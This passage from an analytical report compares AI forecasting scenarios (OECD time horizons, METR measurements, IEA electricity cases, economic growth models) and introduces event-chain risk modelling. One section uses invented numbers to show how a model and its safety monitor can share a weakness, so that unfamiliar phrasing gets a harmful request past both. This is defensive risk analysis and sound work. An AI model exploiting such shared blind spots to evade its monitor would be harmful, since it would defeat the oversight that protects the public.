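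| Simulated robot arm | 1.8 minutes | 6 months | 1 hour | 2 days |

Some of these results are hard to believe. In 2025, an AI agent could complete computer-use tasks that take a human under two minutes. If the trend continues unchanged, it will complete tasks that take a human over a month in 2030, which requires more than 14 doublings. The team also says that the trends outside software are based on less data. The value for science questions in Progress Continues should presumably be "over 1 month" too, because the value given is lower than in the slower scenario.

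The OECD uses calendar time, with 24-hour days and a month of 43,830 minutes, or about 730 hours. METR measures working time, and a person working 40 hours a week needs more than four months to work 730 hours. The 24 days given for software in Progress Continues equal 576 hours, or over 14 working weeks. The accompanying story describes tasks lasting roughly a month, so the figure implies a considerably more capable system than the story does.

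### Why the fast scenario can arrive in 2027 or 2037

In Progress Accelerates, each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. Hobbs and colleagues call that figure "relatively arbitrary" and test other values. The scenario would arrive in 2027 at 30%, in 2034 at 3%, and in 2037 with no acceleration.

The annex does not state the horizon at which the scenario counts as having arrived, but the dates allow a rough reconstruction. If the horizon doubles every seven months, it doubles about 20 times between 2025 and 2037, and 20 doublings also reproduce the other dates. That would multiply the horizon about a million times, from 26 minutes to some 50 years. Constant doubling takes the horizon past one month in late 2031. The sensitivity test therefore relies on horizons far longer than one month, even though the annex assumes that the measure stops being useful beyond that length.

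The dates move so much because each doubling takes a fixed fraction less time than the last, so the total time for any number of doublings cannot exceed seven months divided by that fraction. At 10%, the limit is 70 months, and the horizon becomes infinite in June 2031. At 30%, the limit is just over 23 months, and the horizon becomes infinite in the summer of 2027. A small change to the fraction shifts the limit by years, and nobody can estimate the fraction from a few dozen models with noisy horizons.

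The doubling time at the start matters just as much, and it depends on which years the analyst counts as the trend. The seven-month figure covers the whole period since 2019. When METR re-estimated horizons in January 2026 on its larger collection of tasks, the doubling time at 50% success was 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. At a steady 89 days, 20 doublings take less than five years and end in mid-2030. A "progress continues" scenario that uses the recent doubling time therefore reaches the same horizon at about the same date as a "progress accelerates" scenario that uses the long-run one.

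### The first nine months

The scenarios start in August 2025, so they already have a short record. These are the 80% horizons for software that the rules give, with growth at a constant rate within each doubling:

| Date | Progress Stalls | Progress Slows | Progress Continues | Progress Accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | at most 52 min | 61 min | 63 min | 65 min |
| August 2026 | at most 52 min | 76 min | 85 min | 90 min |
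| August 2027 | at most 52 min | 2 h 45 min | 4 h 40 min | 6 h 52 min |
| August 2028 | at most 52 min | 5 h | 15 h | 50 h |
| June 2030 | at most 52 min | 12 h | 135 h | over 1 month |

In May 2026, nine months in, the three moving scenarios differ by at most four minutes. After a full year, the fastest of the three is 18% above the slowest, well within METR's factor-of-two margin of error. The accelerating curve does not reach twice the constant one until early 2028. Until then, a single measurement could not distinguish the three, even if one of them were exactly right.

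The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and forecasters about AI, reported in June 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of 186 minutes as of May. This is almost three times the highest of the four curves.

The gap remains under either reading of the rules. If the lengthening and shortening apply from the first doubling instead of the second, the moving scenarios range more widely, from 52 to 72 minutes. Even the 30% acceleration in the sensitivity test, which brings the fast scenario forward to 2027, gives only 69 minutes by May 2026.

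Horizons at 50% success had moved away from the curves even earlier. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, six months after GPT-5. The three moving scenarios were then still in their first doubling, which was the same in all three, and each gave a horizon of 4 hours 8 minutes. METR estimated the model's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) says the same result surprised her. In January she had forecast a horizon of 24 hours for the end of the year. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but she went higher because progress might have sped up. By early March she already thought her forecasts for software were "much too conservative", although she did not take the 12-hour estimate literally.

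### How much of the gap is real

Part of the gap comes from a change in measurement. METR's larger January collection raised the estimate of GPT-5's 50% horizon by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes. The OECD's curves start from the old figure, but the newer models were scored on the new collection. If the moving curves started from 214 minutes, they would reach about 6 hours 30 minutes in February 2026, which is inside the confidence interval for Opus 4.6. The 50% horizons are therefore weak evidence that progress had outpaced the scenarios.

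The evidence from 80% horizons is more robust. If we assume that GPT-5's 80% horizon would have risen by the same 55%, it would have been about 40 minutes, and the moving curves would have reached 94 to 100 minutes in May. The reading for Mythos Preview was still nearly twice that. METR also corrected its statistical model in March 2026, but this lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%, so the correction cannot explain why a later reading was above the curves.

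A reading above the Progress Accelerates curve does not show that progress is accelerating in the OECD's sense. Going from 26 to 186 minutes in nine months takes 2.8 doublings of a little over three months each. Starting from 40 minutes, it takes 2.2 doublings of about four months each. A steady trend at the pace METR had measured since 2024 would produce similar doubling times, even if no doubling was shorter than the one before. The most likely mistake in the curves is the seven-month doubling time, which is shared by all three scenarios in which progress does not stall.

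The reading rules out a plateau at twice GPT-5's level, at least on this measure, but progress could still plateau at a higher level before 2030. Hobbs and colleagues note that their trajectories could unfold on other timescales, with rapid progress until 2027, for example, and a halt after that. This is reasonable, but it means no observation before 2030 can refute the stall, because its supporters can always move its start date later.

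Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, gives another reason for caution. He re-analysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly harder for AI than shorter ones. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases, and some of the doublings in the historical trend required little improvement in capability. The OECD's 80% curves start at 26 minutes, near the end of the easy stretch, so an analyst who trusted Fithian's result in late 2025 might have expected growth to slow, but it sped up on the one reading available.

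### Other measures give other answers

A model's time horizon depends heavily on the tasks used to measure it. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applies METR's idea to WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, and estimates horizons of 14.5 hours for GPT-5 and about 38 hours for Opus 4.6, both several times METR's figures. The horizon doubles every 4.8 months on this benchmark, which also suggests that the seven-month doubling time was too long.

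Measures taken from real work suggest much shorter horizons. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's coding agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. This puts the 50% horizon for OpenAI's research work at no more than about four hours. That October, the OECD's 50% curves for software stood at roughly 8 to 10 hours in the three scenarios where progress continues and at 4 hours 34 minutes in the one where it stalls. AI is therefore below all four curves on OpenAI's tasks, although it is above all four on METR's.

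The two results do not contradict each other, because they measure task length against different groups of people. OpenAI's researchers know their own systems, while METR times newcomers, so the same task may count as shorter at OpenAI. The mix of tasks also affects the results. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. A policy team can't reliably infer the level of AI capability in a hospital or a tax office from either chart.

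Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the growth rate does not carry over either. He finds that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. He attributes this to benchmarks favouring clear-cut tasks that a computer can mark over messy real-world work.

OpenAI's own numbers only partly support him. In October the agents succeeded on 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, compared with 23% of tasks half as long in March. At those modest success rates, the length of task they could handle more than doubled in seven months, which is at least the pace of Progress Continues. Agents may be managing longer tasks some of the time while their reliability improves slowly. If so, people who plan to check an AI's work should expect faster change than people who plan to leave it unsupervised. The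 OECD's curves cannot show this difference, because Hobbs and colleagues assume the same doubling time at 50% and 80% success rates.

Some evidence for acceleration does not depend on time horizons. In November 2026 METR published an 11-week investigation of research at Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, the company's models had been improving on a combined index of benchmarks at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and it attributed most of the speed-up, as of October 2026, to AI itself. AI speeding up AI research is one of the mechanisms that Hobbs and colleagues propose for Progress Accelerates. In their scenario, however, the pace of doubling reaches about 1.9 times its starting value only after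 six doublings, in the spring of 2028. The comparison is rough, because a benchmark index and a time horizon are different scales and the finding covers a single company, but it suggests that 10% was a cautious choice for a scenario meant to be fast.

### Where the measurement runs out

METR can estimate a model's horizon only if the model succeeds at some tasks and fails at others. The failures fix the upper end of the curve. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, leaving little evidence of where its abilities ended. The interval for its horizon therefore runs from 5 to 66 hours, which is too wide for Lee to tell whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real or a statistical artefact.

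Adding long tasks makes METR's estimates more precise. When METR more than doubled its number of tasks of eight hours or more in January 2026, the upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But fewer of these tasks remain difficult with each new model, and the OECD's curves extend to 730 hours, about 46 times METR's 16-hour limit. Going from 16 to 730 hours takes five and a half doublings, or more than three years at seven months per doubling.

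In the table of 80% horizons above, the scenarios are almost identical within the range METR can measure well. In August 2028, when they differ by a factor of ten, the constant curve is about to pass 16 hours and the accelerating one is already at 50. The 80% horizon stays within that range for longer than the 50% horizon because it is shorter. GPT-5's 80% horizon, for example, was only about a fifth of its 50% horizon. This makes Mythos Preview's 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes easier to trust than its 50% horizon would be.

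The longer tasks that Kinniment and colleagues added in November 2026 have begun to raise the ceiling. Models still did poorly on tasks that require judgement. They failed to design useful evaluations and, Newsroom America reports, did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, a test that METR included as relevant to automating AI research. A single horizon cannot show both these failures and the continued gains on checkable work, so a future version of the OECD's set would probably need separate curves for work that a computer can check and work that it cannot.

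Longer tasks also make the number harder to interpret. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, lists differences between METR's tasks and real ones that METR itself acknowledges. A program scores every task, none involves other agents, few require care with a limited resource, and very few penalize mistakes. Witkin goes too far in concluding that the benchmark reveals almost nothing about whether AI will transform the economy, because a measure can be unrealistic and still track improvement, as OpenAI's rising success rates on its own work suggest. But these differences matter more as tasks get longer, because a programmer can fix a bug alone in an hour, while a project of several months normally involves colleagues, budgets and changing client requirements.

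Hobbs and colleagues stop their curves at one month for a similar reason and describe the projections as illustrative. In Progress Accelerates, six of the seven kinds of task reach "over 1 month", while driving reaches one day. The extrapolation therefore gives almost no information about how capable AI is in the scenario where that matters most. Readers have to rely instead on the written description and the indicator scores, which came from expert judgement and the research literature, much as in the British set.

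## Scenarios run through economic and energy models

The OECD's rules produce only a time horizon. An economist or energy analyst can calculate a scenario's consequences by writing it as a list of parameter values, such as the share of work that machines can do in 2030, and entering them into a model's equations.

A model's equations keep a scenario consistent. In an economic model, wages and profits have to add up to total income, so nobody needs to check in a workshop whether a scenario's wages fit its growth rate. Analysts can also trace a result to its cause. If they change only one value and run the model again, any difference in the result comes from that value. Readers can't trace differences to a single cause in the British scenarios, which differ in several ways at once.

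The drawback is that the models' equations also become fixed assumptions. They are usually the same in every scenario, and readers are less likely to notice them than an end date or a no-policy rule.

### Four cases for data-centre electricity

In April 2025 the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, published a report called *Energy and AI*. It contains a main projection, the Base Case, and three variants. According to the IEA's *Energy demand from AI*, a chapter of that report, data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity. In the Base Case they use 945 TWh in 2030, and the IEA expects about 1,200 TWh in 2035. The last column of this table compares each case with the 485 TWh that data centres used in 2025:

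| Case | What the IEA assumes | Use in 2035 | Multiple of 2025 use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift-Off | Faster AI adoption, a more resilient supply chain, more flexibility over where data centres go and how they get power | over 1,700 TWh | 3.5 |
| Base Case | Server shipments in line with the industry's near-term projections, allowing for limits on demand and supply | about 1,200 TWh | 2.5 |
| High Efficiency | The same demand for digital services as in the Base Case, met by more efficient software, hardware and buildings | about 970 TWh | 2.0 |
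| Headwinds | Slower AI adoption, local bottlenecks and a tight supply chain | about 700 TWh | 1.4 |

The figure for 2025 comes from the IEA's 2026 update, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. Consumption had grown by 17% in a year, in line with the earlier projections. The IEA's projection for 2030 barely changed, at 950 TWh, although it expected capital spending by the largest technology companies to rise by 75% in 2026. Bottlenecks in energy equipment and chip manufacturing had tightened, so extra spending could not add capacity much faster. A shortage of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need looked likely to last until at least the end of 2027. The IEA concluded that very fast growth had become less likely in the near term, but that demand might exceed its projections after 2030.

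The Headwinds scenario is still possible, but electricity consumption would have to grow by less than 8% a year from 2025, less than half its recent pace, to level off at about 700 TWh around 2030.

The Base Case depends heavily on when growth slows. Consumption grows by about 15% a year until 2030 and then, going by the totals, by 5% a year until 2035. If it kept growing at 15% after 2030, it would reach about 1,900 TWh in 2035, more than in the Lift-Off Case.

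The 230 TWh saving in the High Efficiency Case depends on demand for services staying fixed. Cheaper AI could encourage people to use more of it, and if they used 24% more than the IEA assumes, the saving would disappear. There is some reason to expect higher use, since the IEA reports that the energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold each year, yet data centres keep using more electricity.

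### Why electricity has the firmest anchor

No other part of the AI future has such a firm physical baseline. Energy is conserved, so a power station or battery has to supply every kilowatt-hour that a server uses. Analysts can also build up the total from things they can count:

electricity used = number of servers × average power of each × hours × overhead for cooling and other equipment

As an invented example, a million servers drawing 10 kilowatts each all year, with an overhead factor of 1.3, would use about 114 TWh. The IEA's main input is the industry's own projection of server shipments, and it also tracks the construction of AI data centres by satellite. A data centre takes two to three years to build and the grid that supplies it usually takes longer, so developers have already started much of the capacity that will run in 2028. That makes the capacity partly predictable, like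 the flood that follows Wack's rain on the Ganges, but developers can cancel orders, and the IEA expects some projects to fall through.

The constraints keep the range narrow. The IEA's highest case for data centre electricity consumption in 2035 is about two and a half times its lowest, whereas the longest 80% time horizon for mid-2030 in the OECD's set is more than 800 times the shortest. A narrow range can still be wrong, and the IEA acknowledges substantial uncertainty even about how much electricity data centres use today.

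The electricity total is also a poor guide to what AI does with the power. Generating video or running an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple text query, while the energy per task keeps falling. The same 945 TWh could therefore support very different amounts of useful work. A grid planner can use the IEA's cases without knowing how capable AI will be in 2030, but a labour ministry can't use them to estimate how AI will affect jobs.

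### Tasks, capital and wages

Economists have no standard unit like the kilowatt-hour for measuring the economy's response to AI, so they have to start with a simplified description of work. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, divide all work into very small tasks, such as recalling a theory or noticing that a student looks confused. They rank the tasks by complexity, ideally measured by how much computation a machine needs to do them. In their model, machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity at any given time, and only people can do the rest. That level rises exponentially, as computing power has done.

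The result depends on how much human work there is at each level of complexity. If human work has a maximum complexity, machines eventually pass it and can do everything people can, which is how Korinek and Suh define artificial general intelligence (AGI). If there is no maximum, people always have some work that machines can't do.

As long as labour is scarce, output is

Y = A [K^((σ−1)/σ) Φ^(1/σ) + L^((σ−1)/σ) (1 − Φ)^(1/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

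Here Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings and computers), L is labour, Φ is the share of tasks that machines can do, and A is overall productivity. The elasticity σ measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Korinek and Suh set it to 0.5, so doing one task very well is not much help if another goes undone. They also set L to 1, and the equation then reduces to

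Y = A / (Φ²/K + (1 − Φ)²)

Capital is spread over the automated tasks and labour over the remaining ones, and a shortage of either holds back output. Automation spreads capital more thinly and concentrates workers on fewer tasks. Once Φ/(1 − Φ) reaches K/L, workers are no longer scarce. Some of them do tasks that a machine could do equally well, so a unit of labour earns only A, the same as a unit of capital.

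Korinek and Suh start with machines able to do 60.8% of tasks, a capital stock (K) of 4.6 and productivity (A) of 0.5. Output is then 2.14 and the wage is 1.40, about 66% of output. If automation rises to 70% and capital stays the same, output rises by 19% to 2.54, but the wage falls by 17% to 1.17. At 82% automation, output is 2.80 and the wage has fallen to its floor of 0.50, nearly two-thirds below its starting level.

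But automation also makes investment more profitable, so the capital stock grows. A capital stock about 20% larger would be enough to keep the wage at 1.40 when automation reaches 70%. Korinek and Suh describe this as a race between automation and capital accumulation, and their scenarios differ in how much time capital has to keep up.

### Four scenarios from one equation

| Scenario | Tasks that only people can do | Wages |
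|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Shrink by 1% a year and never run out | Rise roughly in line with output |
| Baseline AGI | Run out after 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| Aggressive AGI | Run out after 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Shrink very fast at first, then slowly, and never run out | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

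All four scenarios use the same values for everything else, including a discount rate of 4% and depreciation of 10% a year. In business as usual, automation takes about 27 years to rise from 60.8% to 70%, which is plenty of time for capital to grow by 20%. The same rise takes under five years in the baseline AGI scenario and about 14 months in the aggressive one.

In Korinek and Suh's model, if human tasks have no maximum complexity, the effect of automation on wages depends on how fast human-only tasks disappear. With their parameter values, the effect changes at two thresholds, 9% and 18% a year. Below 9%, faster automation means faster wage growth. Between 9% and 18%, wages still grow, but faster automation slows their growth. Above 18%, wages collapse. The business-as-usual rate of 1% is far below both thresholds. If human tasks do have a maximum complexity, slower automation only postpones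 the collapse.

The periods of five and 20 years are assumptions taken from an estimate that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, gave in May 2023, so the model provides no evidence about when AGI will arrive. The growth rate after the collapse, 18% a year, is calculated from the equations, but it depends heavily on setting A to 0.5, which means that each unit of capital produces half its own value every year once labour is no longer scarce. If A were 0.3 and nothing else changed, growth would be 8%.

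Three other results depend much less on the chosen numbers. Wages can collapse before machines can do every task. The point at which labour stops being scarce depends on the share of tasks automated and the amount of capital per worker, not on the elasticity σ. A fast enough burst of automation can also crash wages for years even if people never run out of work. These results don't depend on Hinton's dates, but they do require that work can be roughly described as a ranked list of tasks.

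### Assumptions that reverse the result

*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) summarises the four scenarios and names the distribution of task complexity as the key difference between them. Nobody has measured that distribution. Korinek and Suh argue that task complexity may have a maximum because the human brain has finite computing capacity. The distribution might instead have an endless tail if the law or social preference requires human judges and priests, however good the machines become.

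All four scenarios also assume that the economy can keep adding capital without running short of anything else. Korinek and Suh tried a version in which land, minerals or some other input in fixed supply receives 10% of income. With this one change, workers lose even in the business-as-usual scenario, the most reassuring of the four, in which automation is slow and some tasks always remain for humans. Wages peak after about 10 years, and labour is no longer scarce after 25.

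Automating research has the opposite effect. If machines can do enough of the work in producing goods and ideas, technology and output grow ever faster, and wages rise too, even after labour is no longer scarce. In the simplest case, if machines can do half of all research tasks, this happens once they can do more than half of production tasks. Korinek and Suh think automated research and fixed inputs will probably both matter, but they leave a model combining the two to later work, so they do not determine whether wages end up high or low in the long run.

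They also use the model to test a policy. In the baseline AGI scenario, a government that wants wages to grow as fast as possible lets automation run freely for 14 years and then holds it back, so wages keep growing instead of collapsing. The loss of output is small at first, but eventually the economy gives up almost all of the output it could have had. A scenario written in prose could suggest this trade-off but not its timing, though the model's timing is only as reliable as its inputs.

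### From computing power to output

In Korinek and Suh's basic model, automation advances at a fixed rate whatever happens in the economy. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) makes that rate depend on investment. The model has three linked parts. The first converts spending on chips, data centres and research into "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. The second uses effective compute to determine which tasks AI can do and how many digital workers are available to do them. The third calculates output, some of which is reinvested in AI.

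Users can change the parameters on a website. They can raise the cost of expanding computing capacity quickly, change how much computation full automation requires, or cap the size of training runs to simulate a regulation. If a cap delays automation, the model calculates the delay, whereas in Korinek and Suh's scenarios the user would have to enter it as an assumption.

Including this feedback adds assumptions. The model has a single hypothetical planner make every investment decision to maximise the long-run value of consumption, and in the standard version the planner knows the future. It treats displaced workers as either moving smoothly into other tasks or leaving the workforce for good. Epoch AI acknowledges that the first option may understate short-term unemployment and the second may exaggerate the disruption.

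The omissions also push the results in different directions, with no guarantee that the errors cancel out. *GATE* leaves out AI's effect on research outside AI, which may make its growth estimates too low. It also leaves out training data, whose scarcity could delay automation. Treating all algorithmic progress as extra computing power could shift the dates either way, partly because some research suggests that delays in moving data between chips could severely limit training runs beyond 10²⁸ to 10³¹ operations.

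Electricity supply is another weak point in *GATE*. The model makes rapid expansion more than proportionately expensive, but Epoch AI says this may not fully capture limits on power supply and chip manufacturing. These constraints kept the IEA's projection for 2030 almost unchanged during an investment boom, so an analyst studying the next five years would benefit from checking the model's path for computing capacity against the IEA's figures.

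### Growth scenarios from the World Bank and the IMF

International institutions often use much simpler calculations. The World Bank's *How much will AI affect global growth?* (2026) starts with productivity growth of 0.8% a year. AI adds 0.6 percentage points to that rate in one scenario and 1 point in another. In the third, productivity grows by 2.7% a year, matching the best decade any economy has had. The World Bank then passes the change in productivity directly into output.

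Its headline finding is that in the third scenario, the world economy would grow faster in the 2030s than in the 2000s. The World Bank puts the economy's potential growth at 3.6% a year in the 2000s and expects 2.2% in the 2020s, so AI has to add more than about 1.4 points to beat the 2000s. The third scenario adds 1.9 points, and the other two add less than that threshold. The finding therefore follows largely from the inputs, which is fine as long as readers know it. The World Bank cites estimates of AI's contribution that range from 0.07 points a year to about one point, and its calculation gives no basis for choosing among them.

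The International Monetary Fund (IMF) examined the consequences in more depth but used no model. *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) reports on a December 2025 workshop where about 50 IMF staff and outside experts discussed two five-year scenarios. In both, AI becomes able to do a wide range of cognitive and manual tasks by the early 2030s. In "baseline diffusion", regulation, public resistance, poor infrastructure and skill shortages slow its adoption. In "runaway diffusion", it spreads quickly through the whole economy.

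In the baseline scenario, AI is very capable but organisations are slow to use it, a case missing from the British set. Participants expected growth to rise in both scenarios, but less in the baseline. They also thought that in the baseline, licensing rules and unions would protect many older workers, while younger workers would bear more of the job losses. The organisers held policy constant in the first session and let participants propose responses in the second, which allowed them to explore new policies without building them into the starting scenarios.

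Without equations, though, participants could not settle some questions, such as whether prices would rise or fall when automation increased supply but job losses weakened demand. An analyst could use a model to calculate how many jobs would have to be lost before prices fell. The exercise was also not independent of the academic modelling, because Korinek co-organised the workshop.

In its *World Economic Outlook* (2026), the IMF also warns that competition could reduce mark-ups and lead investors to expect lower profits from AI, and that markets could then fall sharply even if AI raises productivity. *GATE* can't represent this risk because it models a single planner, with no competing firms or share prices.

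Central banks' usual models may stop working in the scenarios that worry them most. SEACEN's *Economics of Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Monetary Policy*, from a research and training centre for Asian central banks, sets out three paths. If AI spreads slowly, existing models need only minor updates. If automation is broad but uneven, interest-rate changes have less predictable effects. If AI becomes transformative, economists will have to rethink the basic relationships in their models. An analyst can still run a transformative AI scenario through today's model and get a number, but the output will not show that the equations no longer apply.

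### Why modellers keep it simple

The modellers know they have left a lot out. The World Bank says it chose a simple framework for transparency and clarity. Epoch AI used a planner partly to avoid potentially arbitrary choices about how the AI market is organised, and it notes that it had very little evidence for setting many of the parameters. A more detailed model would have more parameters like these. Readers can also work through Korinek and Suh's equation with a calculator, which would not be possible with a model of 500 industries.

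Korinek and Suh also answer the most common objection to a fixed list of tasks, that new technology has always created new kinds of work. They argue that new jobs recombine old elements. Writing prompts for AI systems, for example, is a new occupation, but it consists of defining a goal, drafting, reading and judging the result, all of which people did before. This reply is fair if AI gets better at those elements, but less convincing if people value having a person do the work, a possibility they cover separately with their examples of judges and priests.

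Simplifying a model is easy to justify when the aim is to understand a mechanism, such as why wages can fall while output rises. It is harder to justify when the aim is to estimate specific dates and growth rates, and hardest when it removes a possible future. Epoch AI left AI's ability to speed up research throughout the economy out of the initial release of *GATE* because, it says, including it would produce growth without limit under many parameter values, which its method for solving the model can't easily handle. Users therefore can't explore the most extreme version of a runaway acceleration in *GATE*, for reasons unrelated to how likely it is.

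Epoch AI hopes to add market prices to *GATE*, because they reflect investors' expectations and could provide an early test of a model. In Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios, capital eventually earns 40% a year after depreciation. If investors expected returns like that soon, real interest rates should already be rising. Barhoumi and colleagues find little sign in current rates that markets expect extremely rapid growth in the near term. Investors may be wrong, but *GATE*'s users can't yet make this comparison because the model has no interest rates.

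## Chains of events from hazard to harm

Economic models track totals such as output, wages and electricity use, so they can't show how a particular accident happens. For that, analysts use a second kind of scenario, the event chain, which comes from safety engineering. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) say that a well-formed chain includes the hazard, the conditions that must already hold, the events in causal order, the points where a safeguard could stop them, and the resulting harm.

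### Event trees and fault trees

According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), the first large-scale use of this method was the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. Its engineers broke a reactor accident into smaller events, gave each one a probability, and combined these into a probability for the whole accident. They used two kinds of diagram.

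An event tree runs forward from a cause and branches wherever a safeguard might work or fail. In an example from Touzet and colleagues, a company releases a model that can write very convincing phishing messages. The first branch is whether criminals adapt it for attacks. If they do, the next is whether existing defences detect the new method, and if they don't, the last is whether the attackers get into critical infrastructure. The possible outcomes range from a minor disruption to a widespread power failure.

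A fault tree works backward from a failure to its possible causes. If several things must all go wrong to cause the failure, the engineer joins them with an AND gate and multiplies their probabilities, adjusting for any dependence between them. If any one of them is enough, the engineer uses an OR gate. For example, if two independent routes into a network succeed with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (0.7 × 0.8) = 0.44. The engineer then looks for minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that are enough to cause the accident, to see where an extra safeguard would help most.

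A bow-tie diagram combines a fault tree and an event tree. Analysts put a critical event in the middle, such as people losing control of a powerful AI agent, with the fault tree of its causes on the left and the event tree of its consequences on the right.

### Why shared causes matter

Suppose someone asks an AI system for help with a crime, and take these invented numbers as an example. The model fails to refuse with probability 0.1. A separate monitor, which reads the answer before the user gets it, fails to block it with probability 0.2. A person who gets the answer causes harm with probability 0.5. The chance of harm per attempt is then 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.01.

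But suppose the company trained the model and the monitor on the same examples of dangerous requests. A request phrased in an unfamiliar way may then get past both. If the monitor fails 80% of the time when the model has already failed, the chance of harm is 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.04, four times as high.

| Outcome of one attempt | Monitor fails independently | Monitor shares a weakness with the model |
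|---|---|---|
| The model refuses | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| The monitor blocks the answer | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| The answer gets through, but no harm follows | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Harm | 0.01 | 0.04 |

Testing the monitor separately might not reveal the problem. If it failed in 80% of the cases where the model failed and in about 13% of the others, its overall failure rate would still be 20%. The tester would report 20% correctly, but the chain should use the 80% rate because it applies to cases where the model has already failed.

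Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) point out in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that probabilities along a chain can be multiplied without assuming independence, provided each is conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded. These conditional probabilities are hard to get because people usually test safeguards one at a time. A fault tree can help. If an engineer enters "unfamiliar phrasing" as a cause of failure for two safeguards, the engineer will find a minimal cut set in which that one weakness defeats both.

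### A warehouse with and without robots

The same method can show what happens when a company uses AI for one stage of its work. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) simulates a hypothetical business that forecasts demand, picks goods in a warehouse and delivers them. One version has no AI, another uses robots only for picking, and a third automates all three stages. Comparing the first two is the closest AI scenarios come to testing a single deployment with everything else held fixed.

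In the version without AI, forecast errors follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 15%. Picking takes 10 time units on average and follows a gamma distribution. Delivery takes about 3 units and follows a lognormal distribution, which allows for occasional long delays. Robots reduce the average picking time to 8 units, but 2% of the time they fail, and the picking time then comes from a Pareto distribution. Perrier chose this distribution because it can produce extreme delays.

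No failure records existed for the AI robots, so these figures are assumptions. Perrier suggests starting from a "lookalike" distribution, such as one for older machinery, assigning a higher probability to extreme failures, and revising the distribution as real data come in.

Perrier links the stages in two ways. The first uses a Gaussian copula, a formula that makes several quantities rise and fall together without changing the distribution of each. Forecast errors are moderately correlated with picking times, and picking times more weakly with delivery times. In each run, the computer draws a value for each stage and adds the three. The second uses a Markov chain, in which the operation is in one of a few states, such as working, minor failure or major failure, and moves between them with set probabilities. AI makes minor failures rarer but adds a small chance of going straight to a major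 one. The computer draws a cost that depends on the state.

Repeating either simulation many times, which statisticians call the Monte Carlo method, produces a distribution of totals. In the results below, the value at risk is the total that 95% of runs stay within, and the expected shortfall is the average of the worst 5%:

| Version | Mean | Value at risk | Expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
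| Copula, no AI | 12.97 | 42.84 | 50.45 |
| Copula, robotic picking | 10.86 | 37.78 | 44.82 |
| Copula, all stages automated | 11.83 | 30.58 | 63.09 |
| Markov chain, no AI | 39.57 | 91.44 | 129.83 |
| Markov chain, robotic picking | 40.36 | 127.64 | 165.64 |
| Markov chain, all stages automated | 43.94 | 166.60 | 210.77 |

Robotic picking lowers the average of the worst 5% of runs by 11% with the copula but raises it by 28% with the Markov chain. The two methods use different scales, so their totals aren't comparable, but they also give opposite results on whether the robots make bad days better or worse. A manager who saw only one set of results would not know that the answer depended on the method.

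Perrier concludes that AI typically lowers average losses but makes severe ones more likely. Of the four comparisons, only full automation with the copula fits that description. Average losses rise in both AI versions with the Markov chain, and robotic picking with the copula reduces both average and worst-case losses.

The copula total also has a basic flaw. It adds a percentage forecast error to two lengths of time, so an error of −30% cancels out 30 units of delay. Before allowing for correlation, forecast errors account for about nine-tenths of the variance in the case without AI, so the total mostly measures a stage the robots aren't involved in. The robots' rare failures have little effect on the total. If the robots never failed, the mean would be about 11.1, slightly above the 10.86 in the table.

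Perrier suggests that robots may be less affected by bad forecasts than human pickers are, which would weaken the correlation between the first two stages. If the simulation includes that weaker correlation, the comparison no longer holds everything else fixed, and its result combines the effect of the weaker correlation with that of faster picking.

These problems are fixable, and Perrier calls the example a toy. A real company could use its own picking records, convert every stage into money, and run both methods. If the results still differed, the company would need to learn how failures spread from one stage to the next before buying the robots.

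### Putting numbers on misuse

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, apply event chains to crime and espionage. They model nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to spying by states. For each one they calculate:

expected annual harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

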